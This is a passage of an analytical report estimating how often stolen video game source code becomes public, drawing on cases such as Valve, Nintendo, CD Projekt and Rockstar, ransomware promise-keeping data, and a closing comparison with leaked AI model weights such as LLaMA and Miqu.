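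The same method gives very different results for stolen games. If ten people had Nintendo's source code for two years before the first posting, *p* is about 3.4 percent. For *Half-Life 2*, with two holders and 12 days, it is practically 100 percent. The figure of ten people is a guess, and both estimates are probably too high for thefts in general because they come only from code that leaked. Grimes acknowledges that using exposed scandals may introduce the same bias.

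The formula also assumes that holders don't influence one another. If half of all ten-person groups were completely discreet, and each member of the other groups had a 10 percent yearly chance of posting, the average would still be 5 percent, but about 56 percent of the groups would keep the files private for two years. Friends who trust one another may therefore be more likely to keep files private than the formula suggests. But a quarrel like the one among the Nintendo collectors can make several people more likely to post at the same time.

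The number of holders, *n*, grows as people copy the code. If one holder becomes two after six months, four after a year and eight after eighteen months, the first two years contain 7.5 holder-years. The chance that the code is still secret after two years is then 68 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single holder. If the doubling continues, the chance falls to 20 percent by the end of the third year.

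The number of people with stolen files can grow even when a holder wants to keep them exclusive. In June 2026 a hacking group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company, and later told Klue it was taking steps to delete the data. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that a second group had obtained some of the data, reportedly because of a mistake by the Icarus operator, and was demanding money from Klue's customers. That group also alleged that Klue had paid Icarus, which reporters could not confirm.

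An arrest may stop one holder from posting the code, but it may also lead others to delete their copies, or to post them out of anger or before the police reach them. Grimes expects the rapid removal of conspirators to cause panic and disunity, and in one version of the model, this makes the remaining members more likely to talk. The GTA 5 leak came three days after Kurtaj's hospital order and may be an example, although the leaker gave a different reason.

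An arrest also cannot undo a leak that has already happened. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, revised an equation so that the chance of exposure never falls, whereas in the original it eventually fell as conspirators died or left.

### Why a buyer would keep quiet

Someone who buys stolen code to use it has a reason not to make it public. A cheat maker who finds a flaw in the code can sell a cheat that exploits it until the studio learns of the flaw. Posting the code would reveal the flaw to competing cheat makers and to anyone willing to report it. A rival studio that posted the code would lose its head start and invite questions about where it got the files. If a satisfied buyer kept the code private, outsiders couldn't tell whether the thief had sold it or given up.

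Sellers have the same reason to stay silent until they have made a deal. So do collectors, who value a file's rarity more than its price. But a holder can't make the other holders cooperate. Suppose someone expects to sell a file for $100,000 in a year, provided it is still private. If nine other people have copies, each with a 5 percent chance of posting it by then, there is a 63 percent chance that none of them will, so the expected income is $63,000. With 50 other holders, it is about $7,700. Any of them could also offer the file for less. As more people get copies, each holder has more reason to sell for less, or to post the file for credit before someone else does.

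Exclusivity is therefore most valuable when a single thief or a disciplined group has the code. The Winnti hackers, who could use stolen code themselves, are the closest example. However, the argument about buyers is based on incentives, not on any confirmed purchase.

A thief can take a ransom for stolen data and also sell it. In the simplest version of Li and Liao's model, attackers have no reputation to protect, so they sell the data whenever the price exceeds the cost of finding a buyer and delivering it, whether or not the victim has paid. Victims who foresee this pay nothing. The model also suggests that attackers who can sell data may not earn the most by being completely honest, even if they care about their reputation. Game code seems hard to sell, so a studio probably has less to fear from secret resale than a company whose stolen data is easier to sell.

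### Do extortionists keep their promises?

The most detailed figures suggest that extortionists rarely cheat in ways their victims can see. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) combined police reports of attacks with records from a company that helps victims respond to break-ins. After removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals, they had 481 cases from 2019 to 2023.

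Of those victims, 119 paid. Three never received a key to unlock their files, and another eight received one that was late or did not work properly. The attackers demanded more money from at least nine, or 7.6 percent, typically by claiming that the first payment covered only some of the locked files or by inventing extra fees. In one case they accepted about €10,000 and then asked for roughly €1.3 million more.

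None of these further demands involved stolen data that the attackers had failed to delete. But victims can't check for hidden copies, so an extortionist who secretly kept the data would look honest in these records. Meurs and colleagues caution that their findings apply best to well-resourced victims and prominent ransomware groups.

The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* describes how British police and their partners took control of the servers of LockBit, a ransomware group, in 2024. They found data belonging to victims who had paid. This proves that LockBit broke promises to delete stolen data, but it is unclear how often, because the agency did not say how many of these victims there were.

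According to Coveware, a company that deals with extortionists on behalf of victims, many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a financial interest in keeping its word (*Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026). But a good reputation depends only on what victims find out, so LockBit could keep the data without damaging its reputation until the police looked.

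*Don't pay ransom on the promise your data will be deleted* (Dissent, 2020) describes Coveware's warning, years earlier, that some groups had published data or demanded a second payment after a victim paid. According to TechNadu, the Netwalker and Mespinoza groups posted data they had been paid to delete, and Conti showed victims fake files as proof of deletion. Krebs on Security quotes Coveware as saying that negotiating to suppress stolen data "has no finite end", unlike negotiating for a decryption key, which keeps working once the victim has it.

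Repeat demands are much more common in surveys than in the police records. In a 2026 survey of 953 security professionals in 12 countries by the security company Proofpoint, 37 percent of the organizations that paid a ransom faced a second demand (IT Brew, *Paying a ransom doesn't stop cybercriminals*). The British figure was 22 percent (ITPro, *Companies are still paying ransoms to cyber criminals despite official advice*). In a survey of nearly 6,000 businesses by the insurer Hiscox, nearly a third of those that paid faced another demand (TechRadar, *80% of firms that experienced a ransomware attack have paid up*).

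These surveys seem to cover a different population from the police records, since 80 percent of ransomware victims in the Hiscox survey said they had paid, compared with about 25 percent in the study by Meurs and colleagues. Extortionists may also have become less reliable since 2023. In any case, a second demand doesn't mean the data became public, and none of these figures measures how often extortionists delete data as promised.

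The type of extortionist probably matters too. GuidePoint Security's *Awkward Adolescence* concludes that small, inexperienced groups are much more likely to deceive victims and demand a second payment. GuidePoint sells security services and bases this partly on its own experience, but the conclusion makes sense because a teenager with one famous set of files has less of a reputation to protect than an established ransomware group.

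Fewer victims now seem willing to risk paying. Coveware reports that only 15 percent of its clients paid in cases that involved data theft alone in the second quarter of 2026, a historic low. Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) notes that its figures come from its own cases and do not represent the whole market. Most victims of the large data thefts of 2024 and 2025 didn't pay either, according to Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026). If this continues, more thieves will be left, like those who robbed EA, with files that nobody will pay for and little to lose by posting them.

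## What share of these thefts became public, and how firm is that figure?

Some of the stolen source code reached the open internet in all five of the main thefts, or 100 percent. That figure is far from firm. It falls to 60 or 80 percent if we count only thefts in which the most sought-after code came out in full. The share for all thefts of game code could be 25 percent or less if many thieves have kept quiet.

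### The cases and their dates

The table lists the five main thefts, then four others for comparison. Where nobody knows when the thieves copied the files, it gives the date the theft became known.

| Theft | Taken | Source code first posted | Not known to be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | About September 19, 2003 | October 1–2, 2003 | Nothing known |
| Nintendo | March–May 2018 | April 12, 2020 | Most of the collection, if the rumored 2 terabytes is right |
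| CD Projekt | By February 9, 2021 | February 10, 2021 | Perhaps *Cyberpunk 2077* |
| Twitch | About October 4, 2021 | October 6, 2021 | "Part two", if it exists |
| Rockstar | September 2022 | September 2022 (samples) | GTA 6, if Kurtaj took it |
| Electronic Arts | By June 2021 | Summer 2021 | Nothing known |
| Riot Games | By January 2023 | None known | All of it |
| Insomniac Games | By December 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
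| Game Freak | By August 2024 | October 2024 | *Pokémon Winds* and *Waves*, if taken |

The figure excludes the 2020 *Counter-Strike* leak and the 2026 Steam archive, which apparently involved no break-in, and the *Metal Gear Solid 2* code, because it is unclear how it left Konami. It also excludes the Warhorse Studios break-in, because there is no evidence so far that the intruders took source code.

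Small errors in most of these dates would not change the count. For example, PCGamesInsider.biz's *CD Projekt hackers put Cyberpunk 2077 and Witcher 3 source code* dates the start of the auction to February 10, 2021, a day earlier than other reports, but the *Gwent* code was online by the 11th either way. A small error could change the count for Nintendo, because Clark had access for more than two months and the first source code came out almost exactly two years later.

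Some of Rockstar's GTA 5 code was already online more than a year before the Christmas Eve posting of 2023, according to *Part Of GTA 5’s Source Code Has Leaked* (Parreno, November 16, 2022). Parreno also reported that the hacker had given the code to someone else, which suggests that a second person had a copy soon after the theft. Insider Gaming relayed reports that the 2023 posting contained the full code. But SiliconANGLE's *GTA V source code allegedly leaked* (2023) describes a failed attempt to authenticate the posting, and Truță (2023), in *GTA 5 Source Code Leaked After September Hack on Rockstar*, wrote only that unknown people had "started leaking" the code. BleepingComputer's look at the files suggests that they are genuine but doesn't establish that they are complete.

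### Counting by theft and by item

All five main thefts became public, if a theft counts as public when anyone openly posted any of the stolen source code. The Rockstar theft clearly qualifies, since Kurtaj's samples and the GTA 5 code both count.

Counting by item means checking whether each set of stolen code became public in full. This requires a list of what the thieves took, and the lists differ. The ransom note reprinted by MCV names four sets of CD Projekt code: *Cyberpunk 2077*, *Gwent* and two versions of *The Witcher 3*. The auction listing added *Thronebreaker*, and VGC's *CD Projekt warns leaked stolen data may include employee details* also mentions the studio's game engine. The same theft could therefore count as four, five or six items.

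Leaving Nintendo aside for now, a reasonable list for the other four main thefts has nine items: *Half-Life 2*, the five CD Projekt games (with *The Witcher 3* counted twice), Twitch's code, GTA 5 and GTA 6. Seven are public, apparently in full. *Cyberpunk 2077* is uncertain because accounts differ on whether strangers could open the locked files, and the GTA 6 code has not become public. The public share is therefore seven of nine, or 78 percent, rising to eight of nine if *Cyberpunk* counts.

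The choice of items can change the result, as in the Nintendo case. By late 2020, people had posted the source code of 17 Pokémon games, counting paired versions such as *Gold* and *Silver* separately and including *Ultra Sun* and *Ultra Moon*, the 2017 follow-ups to *Sun* and *Moon*. Source code for at least six others from the same period had not appeared. If Clark took all 23, then 74 percent became public, but if he took only the 17, all of them did. Vice's *A massive leak of Nintendo source code is causing chaos* noted that exactly what he obtained had never become public. Adding the Pokémon games to the list would also let one theft outweigh the other four.

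Items from the same theft are not independent either. One set of passwords opened *The Witcher 3* and *Thronebreaker* together, so the two releases provide little more evidence than one would.

A better method is to count one item per theft, the newest or most sought-after code. The code of *Half-Life 2* and Twitch is public, and so is that of *Pokémon Ultra Sun* and *Ultra Moon*, the newest Pokémon source code known to have been in Clark's collection. The code of GTA 6 is not public, and *Cyberpunk 2077* is again uncertain. That makes three of five, or 60 percent, and four of five if *Cyberpunk* counts. Even this is probably too high, because we know Clark had the *Ultra Sun* and *Ultra Moon* code only because someone posted it. If he also took a newer game's code and his friends kept it private, we would not know to count it.

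### GTA 6 as the test

The GTA 6 source code was part of a theft that counts as public, but in the count by item it is still private after more than four years. If Kurtaj never had the full code, it should be left out of the item count, and seven of the other eight items, or 88 percent, became public.

Some reports could lead a reader to count the source code stolen from Rockstar in 2022 as public. Carpenter (2026), in *GTA VI Hacker Pleads Guilty To 2022 Rockstar Games Breach*, writes that Kurtaj posted "the clips and source code". But the prosecutors' account, as summarized in Xinhua's *GTA 6 hacker gets seven-year jail term* (2026), mentions only the clips and the threat to release the code.

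It is also unclear whether Kurtaj had the full GTA 6 code. In the week after the clips came out, Harrold (2022) relayed a report that the thief may have targeted the code of both GTA 5 and GTA 6, though the reporters had seen evidence only for GTA 5. In March 2026, other reports described alleged messages in which Kurtaj suggested that someone else had the GTA 6 code and expressed surprise that it had not leaked. GameRiv's *GTA 6 Hacker Reportedly Messaging From UK Facility* calls this unverified and found no public evidence that the full code had surfaced. If the messages are real, they still come from someone with a history of boasting, but they make "withheld" a better label for the code than "never taken".

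The 2026 leaks don't change the answer. In August, Scribner (2026) reported in *The "Grand Theft Auto VI" leak is speeding ahead* that many people believed the leaker had the full game, meaning a playable game. A build came out in November, not source code.

### How much can five cases show?

Five out of five is weak evidence for a rate near 100 percent. Suppose that a share *p* of all comparable thefts become public, and that the five cases are a random sample of them. The chance that all five become public is

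*p*⁵

If 80 percent of thefts became public, all five in a random sample of five would be public about a third of the time. If 48 percent did, this would still happen in about one sample in 40.

The exact 95% interval excludes any share so low that a result at least this high would have less than a 2.5 percent chance, and any share so high that a result at least this low would. With five out of five, no share is too high, so the upper limit is 100 percent. For the lower limit, solving *p*⁵ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.478, so the interval runs from about 48 to 100 percent.

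As a single number, the chance that the next theft of the same sort becomes public is about 86 percent under Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction. The rule adds one imaginary public case and one imaginary private case to the five real ones, all of which became public, giving (5 + 1) / (5 + 2). Without the correction, the estimate would be 100 percent, which would mean that no future thief could keep code private.

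Among the comparison cases, Electronic Arts and Game Freak both lost source code that later became public. Riot is the first clear exception, since no posting of its code is known. In total, seven of the eight thefts are known to have become public, though Insomniac could be counted either way.

| What the count includes | Public | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five main thefts, any source code | 5 of 5 | 100% | 47.8–100% |
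| Same thefts, most sought-after code in full | 3 of 5 | 60% | 14.7–94.7% |
| Same, with *Cyberpunk 2077* as public | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28.4–99.5% |
| Main thefts plus EA, Riot and Game Freak, any source code | 7 of 8 | 88% | 47.3–99.7% |
| Same, plus Insomniac as not public | 7 of 9 | 78% | 40.0–97.2% |
| Same, plus Insomniac as public | 8 of 9 | 89% | 51.8–99.7% |

Adding three more cases hardly changes the lower limit, because in one of them the stolen code did not become public. A claim like "at least 90 percent of stolen game code becomes public" would need a long run of cases without an exception. Even if the code had become public in 35 out of 35 cases, the lower limit would be just under 90 percent.

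### Code that has not come out yet

"Not public" means "not public so far". A careful count in March 2020 would have listed Nintendo's source code as withheld and been wrong within weeks. The source code for *The Witcher 3* stayed locked for more than three years. Statisticians call a case like Riot's censored because observation stopped before the code became public, if it ever does.

One way to handle this is to measure the share that was public at fixed times after each theft. The middle column below excludes Insomniac.

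| Time since the theft | Five main thefts, any source code | Eight thefts, any source code | Five main thefts, most sought-after code in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| One year | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 or 3 of 5 (40–60%) |
| Two years | 4 or 5 of 5 (80–100%) | 6 or 7 of 8 (75–88%) | 2 or 3 of 5 (40–60%) |
| By December 2026 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 3 or 4 of 5 (60–80%) |

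The two-year figure for any source code is a range because the Nintendo code that Clark copied in March 2018 took 25 months to appear, while code copied in late May took less than 23. The uncertainty in the last column is about *Cyberpunk 2077*. Rockstar is in the first row because of Kurtaj's samples. If a reader considers those too small to count, Rockstar belongs in the one-year row, since part of the GTA 5 code was online within about two months.

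Simple division works here because all eight thefts are more than two years old, but it would give a misleading figure if a recent case were included. Warhorse, for example, announced a break-in less than six weeks ago. Nobody has confirmed that the intruders took source code, and if they did, it is too early to know whether the code will be public after a year. Counting it as never leaked would give six of nine, or 67 percent, at one year.

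The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical research, avoids this by counting each case only for as long as it could be observed. With Warhorse included, five of nine codes would have stayed private for the first month. Warhorse then leaves the calculation. Two of the four older codes still private came out within the year. The chance of staying private for a year is therefore 5/9 × 2/4, or 28 percent, so the public share is 72 percent.

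Past delays are weak evidence of whether the GTA 6 code will become public. Four of the thefts in the first table involved important code that was apparently still private after two years. The code for *Pokémon Sun* and *Moon* and for *The Witcher 3* leaked later, while the code for *League of Legends* and GTA 6 has not. Two out of four has an exact interval of about 7 to 93 percent. The GTA 6 code has also stayed private longer than the code for *The Witcher 3*, which had the longest wait in this group that ended in a leak. But according to a second-hand report, Valve engine code surfaced after about five years. If that is right, a wait this long has ended in a leak before.

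### The thefts nobody hears about

The intervals above account for chance but not for how these cases became known. Most cases made the news because someone posted files, demanded money in public or forced the company to make a statement. If a thief copies source code, uses it quietly and is never caught, the theft isn't counted.

If fifteen similar thefts had stayed secret, the five main cases would be five of twenty, and the public share would be 25 percent instead of 100. With five secret thefts it would be 50 percent, and with 45 it would be 10 percent. The exact interval for five of twenty runs from about 9 to 49 percent and barely overlaps the one for five of five. An interval based on only the five famous cases would be calculated correctly, but from an unrepresentative sample.

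The invented figure of fifteen thefts in which the code never surfaced is plausible. Kaspersky's researchers believed that the Winnti group had infected at least 35 companies, mostly without attracting public attention, and fifteen is fewer than half of those. Nobody has published how many of the companies actually lost code. Because a single group was behind these infections, they may also be more representative of professional spies than of teenagers and extortionists.

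Counting unreported thefts would probably lower the share that became public, but some of that code may have been released without attracting attention. Code from a small studio could sit on an obscure site without any reporter writing about it. The *Counter-Strike* code that caused alarm in 2020 had first leaked in 2018 with much less notice.

Counting only thefts that outsiders knew about before any source code appeared removes part of the bias. Valve and Twitch drop out because the posting revealed those thefts. Nintendo stays because Clark had pleaded guilty a year before the first source code came out. CD Projekt, Electronic Arts and Riot stay because their thefts were already public knowledge, and Rockstar stays because the clips came out before the code samples. Game Freak is a close call, but it stays because most of its files seem to have come out just after its notice. If Insomniac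 is again left out, the code became public in five of the six remaining cases, or 83 percent, with an interval of about 36 to 99.6 percent.

This version gives a fairer starting estimate for a theft that is already in the news. It still leaves out every theft that both the thief and the company kept secret. It also overrepresents thieves who like attention, since someone who taunts a company on Slack is more likely than a spy to post its code.

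Some conclusions hold regardless of the number of undisclosed thefts. Stolen source code can become public within days, or years after an arrest or a failed sale. Some of the code taken in a single theft can become public while the rest stays private, so a leak does not mean that the company's most valuable code was released.

Neither the percentages nor the figures for speed can be applied to thefts in general. Four of the five main thefts had led to some public source code within a month, but if another fifteen thefts never came to light, the figure would be four of twenty. Stolen game code has become public at least five times, but these cases don't establish whether most of it eventually does.

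### Is there a larger dataset?

No known public dataset follows source code thefts from the break-in to the final outcome. The closest is the set of 481 ransomware cases that Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied. Because it doesn't depend on press coverage, it could include victims whose names never became public. But their published findings on broken promises do not give the share of victims whose source code ended up online.

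Surveys of businesses have a similar gap, since they don't show what happened to the files of companies that refused to pay. Customer lists and payroll records have different buyers from game code, so even a good figure for stolen data in general would be only a rough check on the figure for game code.

Counting the victims listed on the websites where ransomware groups publish stolen files would repeat the selection problem, because the groups decide whom to list and have little reason to name a victim who paid at once. They may also list a company after taking nothing important. A count made in June 2021 would have recorded CD Projekt's entry on the Payload Bin site as a full release, although most of the archives were still locked.

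## Would stolen AI model weights spread in the same way?

Whether stolen weights would spread depends mainly on who steals them. A hobbyist or an extortionist who wasn't paid might well post a model's weights, as such people have posted game code, but a government or a rival AI company would have good reasons to keep them secret. In the three best-known leaks of model weights, the public could soon download the files. However, only one of those leaks began with a break-in, and all three involved models that an enthusiast could run at home.

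### Code and weights compared

| Feature | Game source code | Weights of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100 MB for *Half-Life 2*; large modern collections reach hundreds of gigabytes | About 2 TB for a trillion parameters |
| Needed to use it | A PC, programming tools and often months of work | Many specialized chips, and software that fits the model |
| Value of exclusivity | High for cheat makers, low for most others | High for a government or rival, and for anyone selling access |
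| Likely thieves | Fans, extortionists, people with a grudge | The same people, plus governments and rivals |
| Interested downloaders | Fans, modders, cheat makers | Researchers, businesses, hobbyists and criminals, though few could run the largest models |
| Traceability | Dates and contents may point to the source | A watermark may identify the leaked copy |

Someone with the right hardware can use model weights almost immediately, whereas source code usually takes a lot of work to get running. But weights are only numbers, and a separate program has to load them and do the calculations. If the model has an unusual design, free software may not run it, and a thief who took only the weights would have to work out the design or steal the program too.

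Weights also lose their value faster than much of the game code did. Nintendo's fans were delighted with source code from 1999, but few people would want a stolen language model once free ones were better. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that researchers think this is narrowing the gap with the United States. If free models match a stolen one within a year, a leak two years after the theft, like Nintendo's, would do little harm. A thief who wants attention or money therefore has more reason to act quickly.

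### Why two terabytes is easier to share than to run

The learned numbers in a model are called parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion of them and each takes up two bytes, a common format:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

Size alone would not keep stolen weights from spreading. Weights of 2 terabytes would take about 44 hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. The Steam archive of August 2026, which people shared by torrent, was six times as large. Rhysida published 1.67 terabytes after the Insomniac theft.

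Running the model is harder because the computer normally has to keep all the weights in fast memory. Some models use only part of their parameters for each word they produce, which saves calculation but not much memory. A high-end gaming card could hold the smallest version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, which a user loaded in about 22 GB of graphics memory in March 2023, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. That version has 7 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, and the rest was working space.

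A model with a trillion parameters would need about 140 times as much memory for its weights. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 H100s. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the chips would cost $625,000.

Needing 25 H100 chips to run a trillion-parameter model would stop most hobbyists, but people can rent chips by the hour. At an assumed hourly rate of $3 per chip, 25 would cost $75 an hour. People can also shrink the model through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 GB and fits on seven H100s, though its answers may get worse.

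Hardware therefore limits who can run a leaked model more than who can download it. But one person with a rented server could let thousands of others use the model through a website. That person would risk a lawsuit from the developer, and a respectable rental company might shut the server down, but a website in a country with weak enforcement could last for some time. So anyone might be able to download the weights of a very large model, while most people who used them relied on a few hosts.

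### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating images. Subscribers used its models through a website and never received the weights. Within about a day, a torrent of the company's image models and source code was circulating on 4chan. The models were adapted from Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that ran on ordinary gaming PCs, so many people already had the hardware and software to run them.

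NovelAI admitted the break-in and tried to get copies removed. In a takedown notice to GitHub, its owner, Anlatan, complained about repositories that linked to its software and said it had caught the same user distributing its "model and development code" for the second time. The files also seem to have been used in other models. In a discussion thread on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, one user accused the publisher of a popular image model of building it from the leaked files. Another replied by asking whether NovelAI had itself stolen art to train its models. The accusation is unproven, but someone can combine a leaked model with others or train it further, and the result may be hard to recognize.

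The LLaMA leak did not require a break-in, because Meta was already giving the weights to researchers whose applications it approved one by one. About a week after Meta announced the model in February 2023, someone posted a download link on 4chan. The security news site CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, and that someone had asked Meta's researchers to add a torrent link to the project's GitHub page. Nobody has publicly confirmed which recipient leaked the files.

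Meta defended its decision to share the model with researchers and had some download links taken down. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. It is hard to know whether the leak led to the wider release, because Meta had already described the first release as a way to open up access to AI research.

The AI model Miqu also came from someone with permission to hold a copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user put it on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that in early tests Miqu mostly matched or beat the strongest model openly released by Mistral, a French AI company. Some users wondered whether Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model, according to VentureBeat. Mensch did not demand its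 removal, but suggested on the download page that the poster credit Mistral.

The leaked copy was quantized, which made it easier to run at home, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy. Mensch did not say whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer. If each customer's copy has its own mark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked, which gives customers a strong reason to be careful. Watermarks deter intruders less, because an intruder may copy an unmarked original or not care whom the mark identifies.

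| Model | Who had the weights | How they got out | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | The company | Break-in, then torrent and 4chan | Admitted the breach; sent takedown notices |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | 4chan and torrents | Defended its release policy; had some links removed |
| Miqu, 2024 | Mistral and early customers | Hugging Face and 4chan | Confirmed the leak; asked for credit |

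The LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI leaks fit the pattern that a leak is more likely when more people have copies, but they provide little evidence about what thieves do with weights. LLaMA and Miqu should not be counted as thefts because they resemble the 2020 *Counter-Strike* leak, in which the code came from licensees. NovelAI is the only remaining case, and one theft is not enough to estimate the percentage of stolen weights that become public. All three leaks also became known because someone posted the files, so, like the famous game thefts, they provide no evidence about thieves who kept quiet.

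### Thefts from AI companies in 2025 and 2026

No stolen weights of a leading model are known to have appeared in public in 2025 or 2026. Thieves did obtain source code and less valuable models.

The theft from Mistral in May 2026 looks most like a game case. The hacking group TeamPCP had hidden malicious code in a widely used set of free programming tools, and the code collected passwords and keys from developers who installed them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group offered 450 of Mistral's code repositories to a single buyer for about $25,000. The group invited Mistral to bid and threatened to post everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. CD Projekt's thieves also promised exclusivity in 2021, but their opening price was 40 times as high.

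TeamPCP said the files totaled about 5 GB and included code for training and running models. At two bytes per parameter, 5 GB holds only 2.5 billion parameters, so the files could not have included a large model at full precision. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had accessed a code management system but said its core repositories were unaffected. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device and reported no effect on its wider infrastructure.

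On September 17, someone again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. The company denied any new intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code on sale looked much like the May material (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If it was the same code, perhaps nobody had bought it in May, or perhaps the seller or the buyer was now reselling it, but outsiders can't tell which, as with CD Projekt.

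The closest recent case to a theft of weights is a break-in in early October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. The company's investigation found that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a small number of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describes the models as incomplete weights. These could be unfinished models or partial copies of finished ones, either of which would be worth less than a complete model. No public posting of these files is known.

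The hackers who breached Fireworks may have had no interest in posting model weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 杨 (2026) connects the attack to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal the credentials for an AI service and sell access to its models through underground websites. The victim pays for the computing, in some cases more than $100,000 a day.

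LLMjacking, in which criminals use stolen credentials to sell access to AI models, suggests a way to profit from stolen weights that game thieves mostly lacked. A thief could run the model and charge for its answers without giving anyone the file. Customers could test the service and wouldn't have to trust the thief's promise not to sell the file to others. The nearest equivalent in games is a pirate server. However, a thief with stolen weights has to pay for chips to run them, while a thief with stolen credentials doesn't, so criminals may continue to prefer credentials.

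Headlines can make other incidents look like thefts of weights. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes this to a packaging error. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, but a programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, and that version stayed online. AI can do this because a program's behavior can be copied from its instructions, but it can't reconstruct a model's weights from the code of a tool that uses the model.

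Suno, an AI music company, also had source code exposed in a breach, but the music blog Nialler9 quotes a Suno spokesperson as saying the code was out of date. In September 2026, security researchers used Claude to get into one of OpenAI's code repositories on GitHub (Deutscher, 2026). In April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that outsiders had gained access through a vendor to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. They could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. An expert quoted in the article thought something like this was almost bound to happen with so many people allowed in.

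### Who could steal the weights of a leading model?

The usual classification of potential thieves comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND. It divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It also lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights and estimates which classes could manage each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The table below matches the classes to game thefts, but only roughly, because nobody knows what most of these thieves spent.

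| RAND's class of attacker | Resources, at most | Closest game cases | Outcome for source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 | Perhaps Twitch | Public |
| Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Valve, Nintendo, Rockstar | Public, at least in part |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | CD Projekt, Insomniac | Partly public; unclear for Insomniac |
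| Leading state hackers in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Perhaps Winnti | No known posting |
| The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | None | None to observe |

Almost all the evidence about stolen game code concerns thefts by the three weaker classes of attacker. Winnti is the only candidate for the fourth class, and it fits poorly because members of the group apparently also stole game currency for their own profit. The game cases can't show what a government would do with something it had spent years trying to steal.

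RAND also defines five levels of security, each meant to stop one more class of attacker. A company at level 3 should keep out crime syndicates and disloyal employees, while level 5 is for a company that a powerful government has made a top target. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, thought most leading AI companies were just finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4. This is one person's estimate, and the companies do not publish such details.

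If the estimate is about right, some crime syndicates and insiders, the kinds of people who have put game code online, could still steal a leading model's weights. Better security should shut out the less capable thieves first. There may then be fewer thefts, but governments would carry out a larger share of them, and the stolen models might never reach the public.

### Would the thief publish them?

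One view is that stolen weights would soon be public. Source code from all five main game thefts became public at least in part, and weights from NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu were free to download soon after they leaked. The owner may have almost no time to react, as happened at Twitch. People who want attention would get far more of it from leaking a leading AI model than a racing game. Extortionists who failed to get paid would have the same reason to publish as those who stole from Electronic Arts.

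People who take this view can also point to the number of people who could copy the weights. A leading model has to run on many machines to serve its customers, sometimes in data centers that other companies own, and every team and supplier with access to the weights adds to that number. The employee who leaked Miqu apparently did it out of enthusiasm, and spending more on security can't rule out leaks of that kind.

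The opposite view is that the thieves most able to take a leading model's weights would keep them private, because they would be governments or rival developers, who don't need money or attention from strangers online. A government could use the model for hacking or military research, and posting it would give its enemies the same abilities. Posting it would also alert the victim to the theft, which could expose the spies involved. A rival developer could study the model or build on it, but would face lawsuits and perhaps sanctions if anyone found out.

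There is good evidence that rivals want these models' capabilities. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA, the American cyber defense agency, said that six Chinese AI companies had conducted large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, without needing to break in or copy any weights. Distillation could make theft less tempting because it is cheaper and safer, or the campaigns could show how much a rival would gain from having the original model.

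However, a rival could make a stolen model's abilities public without releasing its weights. Some Chinese developers release the weights of their own models, and those models could include abilities taken from the stolen one. Outsiders would see only that a free model had improved, and might never learn why.

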